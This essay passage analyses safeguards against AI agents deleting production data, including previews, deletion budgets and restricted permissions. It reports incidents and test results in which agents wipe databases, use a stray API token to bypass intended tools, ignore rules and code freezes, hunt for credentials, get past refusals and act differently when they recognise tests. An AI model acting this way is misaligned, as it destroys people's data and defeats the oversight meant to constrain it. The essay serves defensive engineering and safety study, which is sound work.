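4. The agent has no other route to the data.

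If these conditions all hold, the agent can damage only approved batches, and few of those will be harmful. Good previews and careful checks make harmful deletions rarer, but they don't limit the size of one that is approved. If Maria approves everything without reading it, the server still deletes only what she approved, but that could be all 10,000 accounts. The commit tool and the agent's permissions have to limit the size.

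### When the preview does the damage

In late July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that an agent had wiped the live database of a personal website within ten minutes. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure on its own, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

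The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of a structure with the command `prisma migrate diff`. This comparison needed a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties at the start of each run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database. Prisma reset all 22 tables, erasing users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables disappeared because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files that didn't include them.

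All of this comes from the developer's own report. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July and uses the word "reportedly". It adds that the developer had given the agent access to production and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

The case is a problem for the first premise because the agent was running something much like a preview. It ran a comparison, which is supposed to report differences, but this one deleted the data first. The agent apparently didn't know it was deleting anything, so it had no reason to call a separate preview tool, however good.

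A preview inside `migrate diff` itself would probably have worked. It might have looked like this:

```text
Before comparing, this command will erase:

Database:   production
Tables:     22
Contents:   users, reviews, 130 tool entries, ...
```

A disposable database shouldn't contain users or reviews, so this would have looked wrong to the developer and perhaps to the agent. Prisma could also have prevented the mistake automatically by refusing to empty a database that contained user records. Comparing the two addresses would be a weaker check, because one database can have several addresses.

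In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) blames tools more than agents for such losses. Prisma's documentation warned users not to give the live and shadow databases the same address, but the software emptied whatever database it was given without requiring confirmation. Prisma 8 works out a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure offline, so it has no shadow database to empty. Madden is promoting a product, but removing a destructive step is clearly better than previewing it.

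Relying on a list of dangerous commands is less safe. On 17 July, Prisma (2026) announced that its safety checkpoint for AI agents now also covered `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. Eleven days later, the developer had lost their data because of a command whose name suggests it only compares things.

In several other reported cases, a preview that named the target would have exposed the mistake:

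- In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, the company describes an agent that picked up the live database's address from a settings file. Without that file, the same command would have reached a harmless local database.
- A user's *Critical Bug Report* describes an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that wiped a Supabase database, apparently while trying to reset an administrator's password.
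- *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes a post about a Terraform command that took down the DataTalksClub course platform, including 2.5 years of submissions. `terraform plan` would have listed the database among the resources to destroy.

These cases support the premise for one kind of mistake, where the agent has the wrong target or deletes far too much. They are a poor sample of harmful deletions in general, because people notice an empty database and post about it, but a company may never discover that its agent deleted the wrong 214 customer records. A preview is also much less likely to expose that kind of mistake.

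Even the cause of a loss can be disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television programme. Sources for the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, but the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor".

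### When the checker makes the same mistake

Even if a mistake is visible, the checker can miss it. The share of proposals that end in a harmful commit is the share that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that the check misses. With invented figures:

```text
Wrong proposals   Missed by the check   Harmful commits
1%            ×   30%               =   0.3%
1%            ×   90%               =   0.9%
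```

Of 10,000 proposals, 100 are wrong. The first check lets 30 of them through, and the second lets 90 through, making the second hardly better than no check.

A checker can fall from the first line to the second if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose it misses every error of the agent's that it shares and 30% of the rest. If it shares a fraction *s* of the agent's errors, its overall miss rate is *s* + 0.3(1 − *s*). The miss rate is 65% if it shares half of the errors and 90% if it shares six-sevenths. A second copy of the same model, given the same misleading summary, could plausibly share six-sevenths.

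Some OpenAI results show why a miss rate measured on one agent may not apply to another. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands before they run. Tenten, a company blog, relays figures from OpenAI's safety tests of agents that operate a computer:

| Agent | Unintended behaviour without Auto-review | With Auto-review | Share remaining |
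|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 75% |

With Auto-review, Astra's rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, whereas the results for Sol suggested it would fall to about 0.5%. Astra may have already stopped making the obvious mistakes, leaving ones that also looked reasonable to the second model. But 2.4% and 1.8% are close enough that chance could account for much of the result, and some of the behaviour may never have reached Auto-review.

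People are less likely to misread a filter in the same way as a model, but they get tired. If 1% of proposals were wrong and reviewers missed 86% of those, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 0.86% of all proposals would become harmful commits.

The best way to address this problem is to use checks that fail for different reasons. A rule that rejects batches of more than 300 accounts is unaffected by a misreading of `days_unused < 365`, because it doesn't use the filter. A second model can also help if it reviews the server's preview instead of the agent's summary.

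No realistic check makes harmful commits impossible, and small rates add up. If the agent proposes one batch a day for a year, and the errors are independent from day to day:

| Check | Harmful commits expected in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 97% |
| Misses 90% | 3.3 | 96% |
| Misses 30% | 1.1 | 67% |

Even with the better check, the company should expect about one harmful deletion a year, so the maximum size of a deletion matters.

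### Twenty batches of 500

The third premise, that a commit can do no more than its preview showed, has good technical support. A stored batch fixes the list of accounts, and a check at the commit can only remove accounts from it. The premise still fails for effects that the preview missed, such as an email sent by a trigger. Prisma 8 limits permission in a similar way. According to Madden, the older flag `--accept-data-loss` accepted any loss the command caused, while `-y` in the new `db update` command accepts only the destructive operations in the current plan. An agent could presumably still include `-y` in its first call, before anyone had seen the plan.

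But a limit on each commit doesn't limit the total. If the company allows at most 500 accounts per batch, twenty batches can empty the 10,000-row table, even if every preview is accurate and every commit deletes exactly what its preview listed. The agent doesn't have to be evading the limit. A nightly job that reads the wrong date column could delete 500 customers a night and empty the table in under three weeks.

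Limits on individual queries have the same weakness. Madden's example settings for Prisma 8 include a budget of 10,000 rows per query, which is as large as the whole accounts table. They also block any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, which stops an agent from emptying a table by leaving out the filter. The reversed comparison would still pass because it has a `WHERE` clause.

The company therefore needs a cumulative budget, which limits deletions across all batches in a period. Let Bᵢ be the batch approved for commit *i*, Dᵢ the accounts that the commit deletes, and W the budget for any seven days:

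```text
Each commit:                  Dᵢ ⊆ Bᵢ   and   |Bᵢ| ≤ 500

n commits without a budget:   |D₁| + ... + |Dₙ| ≤ 500n

n commits in seven days,
with a budget:                |D₁| + ... + |Dₙ| ≤ min(500n, W)
```

Without a budget, twenty batches can affect up to 10,000 accounts. With a budget of W = 500, the limit is 500 accounts, no matter how many batches the agent proposes or how carelessly Maria approves them.

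Over longer periods, the budget only slows the loss. If nobody notices a faulty job for *t* days, it can delete up to W × ⌈t/7⌉ accounts, where the brackets mean rounding up. It can delete 2,500 accounts in 30 days, and emptying the table takes at least 19 weeks. A budget is therefore most useful when combined with soft deletes and regular reviews of the agent's deletions.

The server can compute the remaining budget from a log of past deletions:

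```sql
-- in the commit's transaction, after locking the budget
SELECT coalesce(sum(accounts_deleted), 0)
FROM deletion_log
WHERE committed_at > now() - interval '7 days';
```

If the number of deletions already in the log plus the size of the new batch exceeds 500, the server refuses the commit. Otherwise it deletes the accounts and adds an entry to the log in the same transaction. The server uses a lock to make commits run one at a time. Without it, two agents could each commit a batch of 300 accounts at the same moment, and the server would check both batches against an empty log and delete 600 accounts.

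Several other details can weaken the limit:

- **The period.** A budget that resets every Monday allows 500 deletions just before midnight on Sunday and 500 more just after.
- **The owner.** If each of ten agents has its own budget of 500, together they can delete 5,000 accounts. A budget for the table covers them all.
- **The unit.** A limit of 500 accounts doesn't limit the orders deleted with them or the revenue lost. Dropping a column counts as a single operation but removes 10,000 values. The company may need separate budgets for accounts, orders and revenue, and should probably exclude structural changes from the agent's permissions altogether.

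A budget can also block legitimate work. If the company has to delete 2,600 old accounts once a year, a person will need to raise the limit for that job. The agent must not be able to do this itself.

Agents can delete data so fast that the budget has to be enforced automatically. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The Reddit post has since been deleted, and the claim remains an allegation. At that speed, an agent would use up a budget of 500 files in just over a second, before a person watching the screen could react.

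### PocketOS and the token in another file

Everything so far assumes that the agent uses the tools the company gave it, but an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, didn't. The agent was running in the code editor Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model, and working in staging, a test copy of the system. When it ran into a problem with its login credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume on Railway, the company's hosting provider. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

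According to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the agent searched the code and found a Railway API token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the production database by sending a request directly to Railway's API.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway agree on this much but differ on other points. Crane's side comes from his public post, as several news outlets relayed it:

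| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Intended for a limited function, but with broad rights | Had access to the whole account, although narrower kinds existed |
| API | Deleted production data with no confirmation step | Treated the request like any other from a deployment script |
| Backups | Stored on the same volume and lost with it | Looked unavailable, but separate off-site copies existed |
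| Data | Recent months missing | All recovered |

The sources probably disagree about the data because they describe different times. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes PocketOS falling back on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Techzine reported that some recent data could not be fully recovered. Both seem to describe the days before Railway recovered the database. In the meantime, according to Live Science, customers arrived to collect cars from some rental businesses that had no record of their bookings.

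The two accounts of the token fit together fairly well. Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab concedes that the company's setup process didn't make the choice of access level obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work needed.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A model's explanation after the event isn't reliable evidence of why it acted, but the case shows that having the rule in its instructions wasn't enough to prevent the deletion.

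Whether a preview would have helped depends on where the company or Railway had put it:

| Safeguard | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Preview in one of the agent's own tools | No effect if the agent still calls the API directly |
| Preview required by the API, same token can commit | The agent learns that the volume is in production, but can still delete it |
| Preview required by the API, a person must approve | The volume stays until someone approves |
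| Token that works only in staging | The API refuses the request |

The first row is close to what happened at PocketOS. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations for a user to review before they take effect, but the agent at PocketOS never used Railway's agent. It might have used a convenient deletion tool with a preview, but nothing would have made it use that tool instead of the API.

A preview enforced by the API would have corrected the agent's guess about staging. If that guess was the real cause, the agent might well have stopped. But agents in the SEAM tests often went ahead after loading the page that showed an action was harmful, so depending on the agent to stop would be risky. Requiring a person's approval, or limiting the token to staging, would have protected the volume without relying on the agent's judgement. Railway's eventual fix, a waiting period on API deletions,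 makes recovery easier but doesn't prevent the deletion.

In terms of the inequality, the company's total loss has two parts:

```text
total loss = loss through the commit tool + loss through other routes
```

The budget keeps the first part below W, but the second part has no limit if the agent can find a login that lets it delete data directly.

### Closing the other routes

Like PocketOS, Wisp left a way for an agent to destroy data. Its automated pipeline for the production database could run only two safe Prisma commands, but the agent that wiped the database was working in a separate session outside that pipeline.

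Rules that rely on compliance don't close a route either. Madden mentions an agent that wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. This was the July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. The freeze evidently left the agent able to make changes.

In another case Madden mentions, an agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by dropping 87 tables. He points out that when database tools stop a risky command, their error messages often name the flag that bypasses the warning. An agent trying to finish its task can then use that flag. When a server refuses a commit, its error message should explain how to make a new preview, but not how to disable the check.

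An agent may look for a workaround even after a clear refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an agent meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards. When Auto-review had explicitly rejected a command, Sol retried or tried to bypass the rejection in 5% of runs, and Astra never did.

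OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, with another model simulating the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, but Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one of the serious cases, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. The normal interface blocked this, so Astra used an administrative connection to add them directly to the database. In another, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Neither case involved a deletion, but an agent could get around `commit_delete` in the same way.

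For the customer accounts, the administrator can remove the agent's direct access and leave only the approved function:

```sql
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE
  ON accounts, orders FROM agent_role;

GRANT EXECUTE
  ON FUNCTION commit_delete(text) TO agent_role;
```

If the function runs with its owner's permissions, the agent can delete accounts through it without needing write permission on the tables. Removing `UPDATE` matters as much as removing `DELETE`, because an agent that can overwrite every name and address can do the same damage without deleting a row. The agent also shouldn't own the tables or inherit permissions from another role.

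None of this helps if the agent finds an administrator's password in a file. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection. The company should therefore list every credential in the files and settings the agent can read, and find out what each one can delete. At PocketOS, such a check might have found the token before the agent did.

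Providers can make this easier. Railway offers tokens that work in only one project or environment. With its newer remote MCP server, users log in through a browser, choose which projects the agent can access, and get a short-lived token that isn't stored on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools means "it’s not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. It may be true inside the server, but the PocketOS agent went around Railway's safer tools, and another agent with an old token on disk could do the same.

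Prisma plans a service that would run migrations for the agent, so that neither the agent nor the developer needs the database password. The agent would still have a token for requesting migrations, and a migration can drop a table. Prisma says the service can make a backup right before each migration. The company would still need to decide which migrations require a person's approval.

### Tests of how often models avoid destructive actions

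The 1% error rate in the earlier calculation was invented. AI developers publish some measurements of their own models, but these vary too much between tests to replace that figure.

OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with email, project management and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to tempt the models into mistakes, though each also had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval:

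| Runs with a destructive action | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A different test gives a much less flattering picture of the same models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the models had to complete difficult tasks without overwriting changes and data that the testers had deliberately placed in the way. Higher scores are better:

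| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided overwriting | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Sol's score of 0.83 suggests that it overwrote something in about 17% of these tasks, compared with destructive actions in 2.9% of the office tasks. Both tests were deliberately hard, and neither measures how often Sol would delete the wrong customers in ordinary use. The second row shows that a model can get a good avoidance score without finishing its work.

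Anthropic's models have also improved. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions in production systems 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Anthropic later reported that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common with Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7. However, it wrote that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

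A model that makes no destructive mistakes in 300 tasks could still have a true error rate as high as about 1% on similar tasks. Models may also behave more carefully when they recognise a test. Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the replayed Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

Of these, OpenAI's office test comes closest to a controlled comparison of one-call and two-call deletion, because it ran the same models with and without a requirement to ask first. The drop from 2.9% to zero for Sol is encouraging. But the requirement was an instruction, and the test didn't compare a tool that deletes immediately with one that requires a preview, so it can't show how much a preview adds for a model that already asks before deleting.

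A direct comparison would give the same agents the same deletion tasks under three conditions:

1. A tool that deletes in one call.
2. A preview and a commit, with the agent free to approve its own batch.
3. A preview and a commit, with a person or a separate program approving the batch.

The difference between the first two would show how much agents benefit from seeing the preview, and the third would show the added effect of an outside check. Researchers could also replay a fixed set of wrong proposals, as Zheng and colleagues did in ShiftGuard, to test the tools separately from the models. They should count both the wrong deletions that went through and the correct ones that didn't. Giving half of the agents a command line and a stray administrator's token would show how often they bypass the preview tool.
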